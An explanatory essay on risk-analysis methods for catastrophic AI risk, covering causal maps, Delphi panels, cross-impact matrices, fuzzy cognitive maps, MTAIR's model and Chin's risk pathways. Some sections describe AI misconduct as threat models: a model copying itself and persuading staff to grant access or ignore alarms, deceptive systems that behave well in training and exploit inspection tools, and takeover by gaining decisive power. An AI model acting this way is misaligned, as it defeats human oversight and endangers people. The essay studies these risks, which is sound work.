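# Causal mapping, the Delphi method and cross-impact analysis as tools for analysing catastrophic AI risks

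## Why interacting AI risks need their own tools

Causal mapping, the Delphi method and cross-impact analysis are techniques for thinking about uncertain events that come from planning, defence and industrial risk work. A causal map is a diagram in which arrows show how events or factors influence each other. In the Delphi method, panel members answer questions anonymously over repeated rounds, with feedback between rounds on the others' answers and reasons. Cross-impact analysis uses a table showing how each event affects the chances of every other. Researchers have since proposed or used all three for catastrophic risks from advanced AI, meaning risks of very large harm to society, though studies differ on how large the harm must be.

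A developer or government analysing catastrophic AI risks usually starts by listing the harms it fears, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or an AI system that escapes its operators' control, and rating each for likelihood and severity. Such a list helps people avoid overlooking a harm, but it becomes misleading when the harms affect one another.

Several risks can share a cause. If AI developers race one another to market, each has a reason to shorten safety tests, spend less on protecting its models from theft and release systems it does not fully understand. The race raises the chances of accidents, theft and misuse together, so these harms would tend to occur in the same years. A policy that slowed the race would reduce all three risks, and anyone who judged it by its effect on only one would undervalue it.

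One harm can also make another more likely, which is called a cascade. In an essay that introduces disaster-risk scholarship to forecasters, Nathaniel Cooke gives the example of an earthquake that destroys a village's only granary, causing famine and social strife. He also imagines climate change, inequality and AI-powered misinformation pushing a group of extremists to engineer and release several pathogens, and dysfunctional governments failing to respond in time. That catastrophe is hard to classify as a biological, AI or governance risk. Cooke reports that many researchers in the field prefer to ask how much each factor could add to the total risk. He writes about disasters in general, and for AI there is no record of past catastrophes from which to measure how often such cascades occur.

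In a feedback loop, a chain of influences returns to its starting point. For example, serious AI incidents may lead governments to pass stricter rules, which may then reduce the number of incidents. This is a balancing loop, and it makes the risk in five years depend on what happens in the first two. It can only protect against harms that begin small enough for a society to survive them and react. Loops can also increase risk, as when ineffective rules weaken public support for further regulation.

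### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

A small example with invented numbers gives the terms for describing such interactions. Let A be the theft of an advanced AI model from its developer within five years, and B a major cyberattack on a power grid in the same period. Imagine 100 equally likely versions of those five years:

| | Major attack (B) | No major attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
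| Model stolen (A) | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Model not stolen | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The marginal probability of an event is its probability with nothing assumed about the others. Here P(A) is 20% and P(B) is 10%, and these are the figures that an ordinary list would contain. The conditional probability P(B|A) is the probability of an attack given that a theft occurs: 6 of the 20 futures with a theft, or 30%. The order matters, since P(A|B), the probability of a theft given an attack, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The joint probability is the probability that both events occur, and it follows from the other two:

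P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) = 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06.

Someone who had only the list and treated the two risks as independent would multiply 0.20 by 0.10 and get a 2% chance of both occurring, a third of the true figure. They would also slightly overestimate the chance that at least one occurs (28% instead of 24%). This kind of interaction concentrates the harm in fewer possible futures, raising both the chance that neither event occurs and the chance that both do. The joint probability may well be the figure that matters for catastrophic risk, where people often fear that several things will fail together.

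The table does not show why theft and attack go together. Thieves might use the stolen model to attack the grid. If that fully explained the difference between the two rows, perfect security at the developer would lower the attack rate from 10% to 5%, the rate in the futures without a theft. Alternatively, a race between developers might make both events more likely without either causing the other, in which case perfect security would leave the attack rate at 10%. The probabilities are the same in both cases but the right policy is different, so an analyst also needs an account of what influences what.

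### What goes into each method and what comes out

A causal map is a diagram of what a group of people knows or believes about an issue, showing which events matter and using arrows to show which events influence others. Analysts look in it for events with many arrows, for clusters and for feedback loops. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reproduces part of a map of the risks in connecting renewable energy to a local electricity grid, in which missed deadlines, higher energy prices and tenants who do not sign up can all raise the project's cost. An ordinary causal map contains no likelihoods, so a map of the theft example would distinguish between the two explanations of the table but would not show how much difference a theft makes.

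A Delphi study needs a panel and a set of questions precise enough to answer, such as the chance that a stated event happens by a stated date. It yields the panel's estimates, the spread between them and the reasons behind them. Unless the organisers ask for conditional estimates, the answers will be marginal probabilities, which don't show how one risk changes the chance of another. A Delphi study of ten AI risks may then produce only a list of the same ten risks with better-informed estimates.

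A cross-impact matrix has the same events along its rows and columns. In the probabilistic version, experts supply a marginal probability for each event and a conditional probability for each ordered pair, so ten events require 10 + 90 = 100 judgements. Other versions use scores, for instance from -3 to 3. With a completed matrix and suitable software, analysts can work out which events affect the rest most and which combinations of events form likely scenarios. The method takes considerable labour, and its matrix covers events only two at a time, so it has no cell for a harm that needs three conditions at once. Koessler and Schuett add that the technique establishes correlations, whereas causal mapping is about causal influence.

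### Fault trees, event trees and bow ties

Safety engineers have well-established diagrams for tracing how things go wrong. To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An event tree runs forwards, from a starting event through a series of yes-or-no branches to the possible outcomes. A bow-tie diagram has the unwanted event at its centre, with causes on the left and consequences on the right, and shows the controls meant to block the causes or reduce the consequences.

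Koessler and Schuett suspect that fault trees and event trees are too simple, on their own, to give much insight into catastrophic AI risk, because they reduce interacting technical, economic and political factors to binary events in linear chains. The trees can represent some of this complexity. An event tree can show a cascade, since the probability of each branch can depend on the branches before it, and an analyst can enter the same cause at several places in a fault tree. But neither can represent a feedback loop in its standard form. To show how incidents and rules affect each other over time, the analyst would have to redraw the tree for each period.

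Bow ties have a similar weakness. One of Koessler and Schuett's examples is an AI model that copies itself during or after training. The causes include the model's ability to persuade staff to give it access, and the preventive controls include a rule that several people must authorise that access. The right-hand side of the diagram has controls such as automated detection of copies and an incident response plan. But a model persuasive enough to obtain access might also persuade the same staff to ignore the alarm. One cause would then defeat controls on both sides, which a bow tie cannot show because it treats causes, consequences and controls as if they did not interact.

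The simpler diagrams are still useful when a risk resembles a chain, or when the main question is whether a particular safeguard exists. Koessler and Schuett recommend bow ties for that purpose, but advise against using them for competitive dynamics between companies.

### Koessler and Schuett's review

The 2023 review is the main attempt so far to sort through other industries' risk techniques for use on catastrophic AI risk. It is written for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. It loosely defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order.

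Koessler and Schuett began with IEC 31010:2019, an international standard that lists popular risk assessment techniques. They then looked for others used in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biolabs by consulting official guidelines, textbooks and risk management experts. They found more than 100 techniques, although the standard already contained most of the popular ones.

The selection excluded techniques that apply only to business risks, techniques that neglect very unlikely but very damaging events, and many techniques designed for hardware failures. It also excluded techniques for making people perform routine tasks reliably, because no routine task at an AGI company yet seemed able to cause a catastrophe. Among the remaining techniques, it favoured those that can deal with complex interactions between events, combine different people's views and give some clarity about the future.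 It generally favoured qualitative methods, because the likelihood of an unprecedented catastrophe is so hard to quantify, but included some quantitative ones. The final list has ten techniques, with three for identifying risks, five for analysing them and two for judging whether they are acceptable. Causal mapping, the Delphi method and cross-impact analysis are among the five for analysing risks.

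The three received different grades:

- **Causal mapping: "recommended".** Koessler and Schuett assume that companies already do something like it on whiteboards, and advise them to try the full technique, preferably with software, and to update the maps as knowledge grows. It is cheap and fairly simple. They suggest, for instance, mapping how one dangerous capability of a model helps or hinders the development of another.
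- **Delphi: "strongly recommended".** They would use it to estimate the likelihood of key risks, above all before a company deploys a new model, and would bring in outside forecasters with a strong record. A study can take anything from a couple of days to months, and outsiders may need confidential information.
- **Cross-impact analysis: "encouraged".** They reserve it for particularly important decisions, such as a deployment. A company could begin with its own experts and existing software, and should try to obtain probabilities instead of scores.

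The ranking is slightly odd if interaction is the main concern. Cross-impact analysis is the only one of the three methods designed to handle both likelihoods and interactions, but it has the weakest endorsement. The strongest goes to Delphi, which does the least about interactions unless someone asks the right questions. This seems to be because cross-impact analysis is complicated, can take several months and has less evidence behind it. Koessler and Schuett found theoretical arguments for its accuracy but no empirical studies, while for Delphi they found research on accuracy, though mostly for near-term forecasts.

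They also identify a problem that is hard to reconcile with their own selection tests. Most software for cross-impact analysis relies on Monte Carlo simulation, which samples repeatedly at random from the stated probabilities and so directs attention to the most likely scenarios. In 10,000 runs, an outcome with a probability of one in 100,000 will usually not appear. An analyst can add runs or search deliberately for the rare outcome, but one who looks only at the most common scenarios could miss the catastrophe that prompted the analysis.

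The grades are the considered judgement of two researchers, not the results of trials inside an AI company. The researchers describe their suggestions as fairly general and say the ten techniques will not be sufficient without methods made for AI, such as tests of models for dangerous capabilities. They also advise using several techniques together.

### Developments since 2023

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a broad range of distinct tasks. It has entries for causal mapping, Delphi, cross-impact analysis and bow ties, all in the public domain so that standards writers can copy them directly. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately left out advice on whether or when to use each measure, so the catalogue makes the methods easier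 to find but doesn't strengthen the case for them.

The European Union has gone further in asking for risk modelling, but has not chosen a method. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission released a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission would start enforcing them.

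The relevant commitments apply to providers of the most advanced models. In the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of that part of the Code, signatories undertake to model each systemic risk they identify, using "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". The glossary defines this modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk from a model might materialise, which is close to the purpose of a causal map. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but a qualitative score such as "moderate" is enough. "Expert interviews and/or panels" are among the suggested ways to gather information, along with web searches and literature reviews. The commitments, their measures and the glossary do not name causal mapping, Delphi or cross-impact analysis.

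An appendix to the Code lists "compounding or cascading" among the characteristics that can help make a risk systemic, and explains that such a risk can trigger others. But the Code has signatories analyse risks one at a time, beginning with four that all of them must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories then have to decide whether each risk, and also "the overall systemic risk", is acceptable. To get from separate scores to an overall judgement, they must assume something about how the risks combine, and the Code leaves the choice of assumption to them.

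Companies that signed the Code have since discussed forecasting with the Commission in a joint taskforce. At its third meeting, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants considered forming an industry-wide view by combining companies' estimates of when AI systems might reach more dangerous levels of capability. The Code already allows signatories to use such aggregate forecasts. In a Delphi study, panellists would also see one another's reasons and could revise their answers. A pooled date for each capability would still be a marginal estimate, which doesn't show how one company reaching that level would change its competitors' pace.

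## A causal map of milestones towards transformative AI

A causal map is usually made in a group exercise, which Koessler and Schuett break into four steps. Their example, the renewable-energy map, comes from *Systemic risk elicitation* (Ackermann, Howick and colleagues, 2014). That paper describes a mapping process for managers who have to work with many parties and face risks that affect one another.

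The group begins by collecting events, such as the missed deadlines in the energy project. Participants don't have to estimate how likely an event is, so a tenant can contribute as easily as a risk analyst. They then sort the events into clusters, such as suppliers, tenants and project management. An almost empty cluster may be a sign that the wrong people are taking part.

In the third step, the participants draw the arrows, and anyone can question them. Someone might point out that higher energy prices would make tenants keener to join a renewable scheme as well as raise the project's costs, and the group could then add an arrow for that effect. Finally, they study the whole map for central events and loops. Cost overruns stand out in the energy map because several arrows lead to them.

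A loop can easily go unnoticed until someone draws it. Suppose, as an invented addition to the example, that a higher cost per tenant raises the price of joining, a higher price reduces the number of tenants, and fewer tenants raise the cost per tenant. To classify the loop, the group marks each arrow with a plus if the two factors move in the same direction and a minus if they move in opposite directions. An even number of minuses makes the loop reinforcing, and an odd number makes it balancing. This loop has two minuses, so it is reinforcing, and a small rise in cost could lead to further rises. A finance manager listing cost risks and a tenant officer listing tenant risks would each have seen only part of the loop.

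Groups can work with sticky notes on a whiteboard or with software, which costs up to a few thousand dollars and lets people take part remotely and anonymously. Koessler and Schuett think anonymity might make it easier for experts from rival AI companies to work on the same map. Mapping can also be quick. *Knowledge Acquisition Using Group Support Systems* (Pyrko, Eden and Howick, 2019) describes a project in which experts from seven European cities took three one-day workshops to map the risks facing cities.

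### Warning signs instead of dates

The best-known causal map about AI covers capabilities rather than harms. It appears in *Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They wanted early warning of transformative AI, by which they meant advances that could change society in significant and hard-to-reverse ways. They set no threshold for catastrophe, but argued that some of AI's harms may be too great for governments to deal with afterwards.

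They were dissatisfied with surveys that ask experts when AI will reach a given level. Experts give widely different dates, and the surveys do not show why they disagree, what would change their minds or what to watch for. Projects that track AI progress, by contrast, follow many indicators without working out which matter most. A map of how milestones depend on one another could connect the forecasts with the tracking by showing which present-day research leads towards that level of AI.

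The idea rests on the assumption that a few underlying capabilities often unlock many others. Cremer and Whittlestone give the example of stochastic gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small corrections and arguably helped make possible unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. If future progress follows the same pattern, a milestone with many arrows leading out of it deserves special attention. So does a bottleneck, a milestone that must be reached before an important later one can be. Cremer and Whittlestone call both kinds "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

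One of Cremer and Whittlestone's two illustrations, a plan they did not carry out, concerns election manipulation. It comes closer to a risk analysis than the map the paper is known for. Researchers would interview people who run online influence campaigns and ask what holds them back. The interviewees might say that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language experts, developmental linguists and evolutionary biologists would then map the advances that would make bots more convincing, and vote on any arrows they could not agree on. A regulator could monitor the most central advances, perhaps software that detects the mood of a text.

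### Twenty-five interviews and two mapmakers

The other illustration is about high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that performs at the level of an average human adult on the main cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. The milestones came from interviews with 25 people. According to Cremer and Whittlestone's earlier workshop paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, nine worked in machine learning and five in other areas of computer science with a specialisation in AI. The rest included three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians and one expert on animal cognition.

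The interviewers asked about the limits of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks behind most modern AI. They did not ask for milestones directly, because few people are experts on the route to an unprecedented technology. They asked interviewees, for example, what they believed deep learning would never be able to do. Each limitation then became a milestone. If someone said that neural networks could not reason about causes, "causal reasoning" went on the list. The resulting table lists 34 capabilities, ranging from grammar and common sense to conscious perception, some of which may be different names for the same thing.

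Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, so the published map combines 25 people's views on what was missing with two people's views on how the missing pieces relate to each other. They call the map "far from definitive", and in the workshop paper they describe it as one of many possible, citing an earlier survey in which experts found many different relationships between milestones plausible.

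Three capabilities came out as central:

- **Internal representations.** An AI system would form abstract descriptions of what it takes in, keep their parts separate and attach symbols to them for reuse. Arrows lead from here to grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- **Flexible memory.** A system would store knowledge in a form that it can retrieve and revise in new situations.
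- **Positing unobservables.** A system would use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or another person's intention. On the map this depends on forming concepts and in turn supports reasoning about causes.

An appendix gives reasons for the arrows around flexible memory. The arrow into it comes from internal representations, because a system has to compress what it perceives before it can store it efficiently. Five arrows lead out, including one to reinterpreting old data, which requires a system to retrieve and alter what it has stored. Another leads to acting where rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them, which requires a system to remember those actions and keep updating its best guess about what works. The other three lead to learning from changing data, continual learning and reasoning by analogy. These arguments are sensible, but the paper presents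 them as hypotheses for a wider group of experts to examine and does not test them.

The choice of canaries also involved discretion. The 2020 workshop paper used the same table of limitations but named only two canaries; the third, positing unobservables, was added the following year. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that somebody has to decide how many arrows count as a significant number. They lean towards a low threshold because watching an unimportant milestone wastes some effort, while missing an important one could leave society unprepared. When Koessler and Schuett cite the map, they write that Cremer and Whittlestone "found" these three capabilities may be particularly crucial, though "suggested" would be closer to the original.

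The map's arrows have no weights. The workshop paper proposed a type of map that allows them, but left them for experts to try later. The 2021 paper neither favours nor rules out numbers, but warns that they could give a false sense of certainty on such broad questions. The workshop paper also drew only positive arrows, which show one capability helping another. Without negative arrows, the map cannot contain a balancing loop, so it cannot show progress slowing itself down.

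### The milestones in hindsight

The table is now mainly a record of what experts thought deep learning lacked around 2020. Commercial AI systems write grammatical prose, answer questions about long texts and photographs, and work through mathematical proofs, so several of the milestones are no longer far off.

Other milestones have no agreed criterion for when they have been reached. The table defines continual learning as "the ability to learn continuously as new data is acquired". A chatbot can save notes from one conversation and read them in the next without any change to its underlying neural network. Researchers would disagree about whether that counts as continual learning. It is also unclear what test anyone could use for conscious perception.

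The arrows are harder to check than the milestones, because an arrow on this map means only that progress on one capability makes progress on another more likely. Almost any order of arrival is compatible with that. For example, the map has an arrow from good internal representations to grammar. Language models learned grammar from training on large amounts of text, without a separate and widely recognised breakthrough in representation beforehand. They may have formed the right representations along the way, or grammar may never have needed them. In the first case, the arrow was correct but useless as a warning, because the canary and the event arrived together and only the event was easy to see.

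Cremer and Whittlestone accept that the accuracy of their method is an open question, which researchers can answer only by trying it and comparing its predictions with later progress. That comparison would require a map with a test for each milestone and a stricter meaning for each arrow, such as "B will not happen before A".

### Fuzzy cognitive maps

The workshop paper proposes using a fuzzy cognitive map, which Bart Kosko introduced in 1986. The map is "fuzzy" because every factor has a value between 0 and 1 for how far it is present. Every arrow can have a weight, whose sign shows whether the influence is positive or negative and whose size shows how strong it is. A computer can then work out how a change in one factor spreads through the map. Cremer and Whittlestone note that people have used such maps in environmental science and strategic planning.

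Consider three factors with invented weights:

- competition between AI developers lowers safety testing (-0.6)
- testing lowers the number of serious incidents (-0.5)
- incidents raise testing, because companies react to them (+0.4)

The indirect effect of competition on incidents is the product of the weights along the route, -0.6 × -0.5 = +0.3. More competition means less testing, which means more incidents. The product around the loop between testing and incidents is -0.5 × 0.4 = -0.2, which is negative, so the loop is balancing.

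To simulate the map, an analyst also needs a rule for updating the values. A common one takes a factor's old value, adds each incoming weight multiplied by the value of the factor it comes from, and puts the total through a logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1:

new value = f(old value + sum of weight × influencing factor), where f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x)).

If testing starts at 0.5 and incidents at 0.2, the new value for incidents is f(0.2 - 0.5 × 0.5) = f(-0.05), or about 0.49. Incidents have more than doubled, although the only arrow leading to them is negative.

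The function causes this jump because it turns zero into 0.5, so a factor whose total is close to zero moves to the middle of the scale whatever its starting point. With no arrows leading to them, incidents would have risen further, from 0.2 to 0.55, and settled at about 0.66 after more updates. Testing did reduce incidents compared with that, but someone who read 0.49 as a forecast would conclude that accidents would surge in a world with moderate testing.

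It makes more sense to compare two runs of the same map. No arrow leads to competition, so the analyst can hold it at a low or a high value and update the other two factors until they stop changing:

| Competition | Testing settles at | Incidents settle at |
|---|---|---|
| Held at 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Held at 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

As expected, more competition gives less testing and slightly more incidents. The levels mean very little, because they depend on the version of the rule even when nothing about AI companies has changed. Some versions leave out the factor's old value, and with the same weights incidents then settle at 0.44 and 0.45.

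Even the direction of an effect is reliable only when every route between the two factors has the same sign. Suppose a participant argues that competition also gives companies a reason to avoid embarrassing failures, and adds a direct arrow from competition to incidents with a weight of -0.2. Adding up the two routes gives 0.3 - 0.2 = +0.1, so competition should still increase incidents. But in the simulation using the first rule, incidents fall from 0.54 when competition is low to 0.52 when it is high. The two methods therefore disagree on a question that a policymaker might well ask. This happens because the logistic function shrinks an influence each time it passes through a factor, so the route through testing loses more of its strength than the direct arrow.

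A fuzzy cognitive map can therefore help a group check whether its conclusion depends on one disputed weight. It cannot give the probability of an incident, because a value of 0.57 is neither a probability nor a count of incidents. To estimate that probability, an analyst has to turn the map into a probability model, as some studies of routes to AI catastrophe do.

### How far to trust a map drawn by a group

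All of this analysis is based on what the participants believe. In their work on building maps from interviews, Pyrko and Dörfler describe a causal map as a representation of some aspects of a person's thoughts about a problem. A merged map represents several people's thoughts. If all of them wrongly believe that testing prevents incidents, the arrow linking the two will look well supported.

The usual remedy is to invite a wider range of people. Spekkink (2025) describes six workshops in a Dutch farming area where people disagreed about what determines the ecological quality of ditches. The 25 stakeholders drew separate maps, which the researchers then combined. Separate workshops stop one confident speaker from influencing everybody, and an arrow that several groups draw independently is better supported than one that a single group agreed on. Separate workshops don't help with mistakes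 that a whole profession shares, however, and Cremer and Whittlestone expect a large and varied group to find it harder to agree on one map.

But a map of beliefs can help researchers find ways to test them. The workshop paper suggests investigating whether better memory structures improve an AI system's performance in environments with unclear and delayed rewards, which would test one of the map's arrows from flexible memory. If two experts only gave different dates for human-level AI, their disagreement would not suggest an experiment like this.

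Counting arrows is a poor way to measure importance. A milestone with five arrows might make five others only slightly easier, while one with a single arrow might be essential to the milestone it leads to. Cremer and Whittlestone deal with this by treating bottlenecks as canaries too. The count also depends on how finely the group divides its subject. If the three-factor map listed cyber incidents, laboratory accidents and financial losses separately, testing would have three outgoing arrows instead of one, though its effects would be the same. The milestone map has this problem too. It puts representation, variable binding and disentanglement, which the interviewees' table lists separately, in a single box, and that box is one of the most connected. It may be central, and a group could test this by splitting the box, removing doubtful arrows one at a time and checking whether the same milestones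 remain central.

Ordinary arrows have no strength or timing either. Early warning is useful only if there is a gap between the canary and what follows, and Cremer and Whittlestone concede that some capabilities could unlock the next ones very quickly. They leave timescales to future work. In the three-factor example, companies might cut testing within weeks of a competitor's launch but take a year to expand it after an incident, and incidents would build up in the meantime. The fuzzy map treats both reactions as taking one step. Participants could write a strength and a delay on every arrow, but 34 milestones allow 34 × 33 = 1,122 arrows, and a group that has to guess hundreds of numbers will probably not think hard about each one. Asking for strengths and delays only on the arrows that affect the conclusion would be more practical.

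The organisers also influence the map, because they choose the participants, word the opening question, merge similar entries and decide when to stop. In the milestone study, the organisers asked what deep learning could not do, which produced a map on which progress means overcoming deep learning's weaknesses one by one. Such a map was unlikely to include a route on which larger models overcame many of them together. The organisers must also choose the event of concern before they begin, and the method does not help them choose it.

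Anonymous software can reduce the influence of senior participants, but the organisers still write the question. Recording the reason for each arrow, as the appendix does for flexible memory, is a better protection because it lets outsiders dispute a particular link. Cremer and Whittlestone warn that a good map of which AI capabilities unlock others could also serve as a research plan for anyone trying to build the technology faster, so publishing one has a drawback that the energy project did not have.

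## Causal maps of routes from advanced AI to catastrophe

Cremer and Whittlestone's map stops once AI reaches a certain level of capability. Two other projects continue from there to catastrophe. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) maps a debate. Its nodes are mostly disputed claims, and its arrows show which claims are relevant to which others. A 2025 paper by Ze Shen Chin maps events, each leading to the next until somebody is harmed.

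### How MTAIR turned arguments into nodes

MTAIR began posting its map in July 2021, in a series titled *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*. Sam Clarke, David Manheim and colleagues summarised it in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). The map builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the debate's "cruxes", the disagreements on which people's conclusions depend. The team drew on a literature review and comments from other researchers, and rebuilt the diagram in Analytica, a program for making decision models.

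The map has several modules, each of which is a smaller map. It begins with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, and inputs such as progress in hardware. These feed into the possible routes to high-level machine intelligence, which the project defines as machines that can do, or quickly learn, almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do. Further modules cover how fast AI would improve after that, whether trained systems would develop goals of their own, and how much different kinds of safety research would help. The final modules cover the catastrophic outcomes, each of which is a point after which an existential catastrophe becomes very likely.

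MTAIR's map is only partly causal. An arrow from A to B means that information about A should change one's estimate of B. Sometimes this is because A causes B, but not always. For example, the map has an arrow from human evolution to the behaviour of future AI because some researchers treat evolution as evidence of what optimisation tends to produce.

### One branch, from training to takeover

*Modeling Risks from Learned Optimization*, part of the series, covers the worry that training could produce a system that pursues the wrong goal. Its example is an algorithm that should find the shortest way out of any maze. If every door in the training mazes is red, including the exit, training may produce an algorithm very good at finding red doors. It would do well until someone put it in a maze with a different exit.

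In the map, this leads to a failure only if four conditions hold, each assuming the ones before it:

1. The advanced AI system contains a "mesa-optimizer", a learned algorithm that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal.
2. Its goal matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere.
3. The mismatch is bad enough to make the system unsafe.
4. The people in charge fail to stop its deployment.

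With invented probabilities of 50%, 80%, 50% and 40%, the chance of all four is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 8%.

The arguments for and against each condition feed into it. For the first condition, one node is the claim that a system which searches for solutions handles new tasks better than a collection of specialised algorithms. Someone who expects specialised algorithms to be good enough can reject that node and see what changes. Another node represents whether the training task is generic, like predicting the next word in a large body of text, or narrow, like solving worded maths problems.

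The team handles the analogies in a separate calculation, which starts with a prior probability that an optimising system contains a mesa-optimizer and updates it on evidence from today's machine learning, firms in an economy and humans under natural selection. For example, the prior might be 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the evidence from humans is three times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, and the evidence from firms is twice as likely, the odds become 6 to 4, or 60%. This method, a naive Bayes classifier, assumes that each analogy provides independent evidence. If firms only seem relevant because they are made up of humans, the second update counts the same evidence twice, and the answer should be nearer 43%, the result from the human evidence alone.

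Deception affects the third and fourth conditions. The post compares a deceptive system to an employee on trial who works hard to get the job and then does the minimum. Such a system is less likely to be safe, and its overseers are less likely to notice the danger. Research into tools for inspecting AI systems should help overseers, but it could make things worse if a deceptive system exploits weaknesses in the tools.

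A failure of this kind makes the system harder to correct, so people are less likely to be able to fix problems as they appear. If they also haven't found a way to make the system safe in advance, the system is misaligned, meaning its aims conflict with human interests. In one module of the map, this becomes a catastrophe if the project that controls the system, or the system itself, gains enough power to neutralise all opposition. The team treated control of more than half of world GDP as an upper bound on the advantage required, since people with far less have gained control of countries through manipulation.

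If no one gains that much power, misalignment can still lead to two of the three outcomes in a separate loss-of-control module. AI systems may slowly steer society by poor measures of what people want, or many systems may fail together. The third comes from destructive competition and does not require misalignment. An ordinary list of harms would not show that some of these outcomes exclude each other. The loss-of-control outcomes arise only if no single project takes over, so a policy that prevents a takeover leaves more room for them.

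### How far MTAIR got with probabilities

The project planned to ask experts for probabilities, enter them in the map and use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the chance of each outcome. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, another post in the series, reports that the team had tried out its methods internally but had not yet used them with outside experts.

Disagreement over vocabulary made it hard to collect meaningful probabilities. Researchers disagreed about what a mesa-optimizer is, so two people who gave a 30% chance of one emerging might have meant different things. People who were not already worried about the problem would struggle to answer, which would bias the panel. The team therefore began by asking participants to sort cards with AI safety terms on them into groups and explain their choices. It had not worked out how to summarise the results except through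 long discussion. It also planned to add nodes to the map for the unreliability of long-term forecasts and for mistakes in the map itself. In its post, the team acknowledged that the map might prove more useful than any numbers attached to it.

The 2022 report describes an initial software version that can accept probability estimates, which is still some way from a forecast. The team also listed simplifications in the catastrophe modules. The logic was more binary than the team thought justified, and the map left out recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds with both aligned and misaligned systems. The branch above did not explicitly include alternatives to the main theory of learned optimisation.

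*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) describes a smaller, more fully quantified model, built in Analytica. It assigns probability distributions to the steps into which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument for AI takeover. According to the paper, people who discussed the model thought Carlsmith's structure was biased towards optimism because it makes survival too easy: catastrophe requires every step, so survival requires only one to fail. If six independent steps each have an 80% chance of occurring, the risk of catastrophe is 0.8⁶, or 26%. But if survival requires avoiding six independent dangers, each with a 20% chance of occurring, the chance of survival is 26%. The discussants did not want to switch to this pessimistic structure either. Their dispute is about how the map should be structured, so better estimates for each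 node would not settle it.

### Six pathways and seven dimensions

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoided these difficulties by leaving out probabilities and telling one concrete story for each risk. Like Koessler and Schuett, Chin set a loose threshold for catastrophe, such as several million deaths. The six risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental harm and geopolitical conflict. AI companies commonly test for capabilities related to the first three. Chin added the others because they have different characteristics and more people now regard them as credible.

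Chin describes each risk on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Distinction | How the six risks differ |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate or accidental | CBRN and cyber are deliberate; sudden loss of control varies; the rest are accidental |
| Competency | The AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails | CBRN, cyber and sudden loss of control come from success; environmental and geopolitical vary |
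| Entity | Humans, AI or both | Humans for CBRN, AI for sudden loss of control; the rest vary |
| Polarity | One agent or several interacting | Several for gradual loss of control; one for CBRN, cyber and sudden loss of control; the rest vary |
| Linearity | A direct path, or one with loops and cascades | Gradual loss of control and geopolitical are non-linear |
| Reach | Harm to those involved, or to third parties | Environmental and geopolitical harm third parties |
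| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of another effect | Geopolitical is second-order |

The dimensions are meant to suggest safeguards. For example, checks on customers' identities may help against deliberate misuse but do little about accidents. But some of the classifications are hard to follow. Chin describes the competency and order of gradual loss of control as "variable" in the text, but lists them as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table. Chin also classifies CBRN harm as confined to those involved, although most victims of a pandemic would have nothing to do with the attack. Environmental harm is classified as linear, but *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, describes several feedback loops, including one that links AI-generated misinformation to gaps in governance.

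In the biological pathway, for example, a developer builds and releases a biological design tool, a specialised AI system for biology. A malicious actor uses it to help design a biological agent, then produces and releases the agent, and many people are injured or die. AI's role is uplift, the increase in an attacker's chances, reach or damage from using AI. Early safeguards can limit what the tool can do, and later ones can make a pandemic less likely or less severe. Chin compares the scenario with the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. The attacker had expert knowledge and sophisticated equipment, and the fear is that AI could let people with less of both carry out a similar attack.

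Each of the other five risks could affect this pathway, though none appears in it. The geopolitical pathway starts with an AI race, which could push developers to release the design tool with fewer checks. Hackers could steal a restricted version of the tool. An outbreak of unknown origin could raise tensions between countries. People who had lost their incomes to automation, as in Chin's gradual loss of control, would be less able to protect themselves, and climate change could weaken the health services responding to the outbreak. The closest overlap is with sudden loss of control, since in Chin's example a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons and builds drones. Both pathways include making a biological weapon, so stricter control of laboratory materials could interrupt either.

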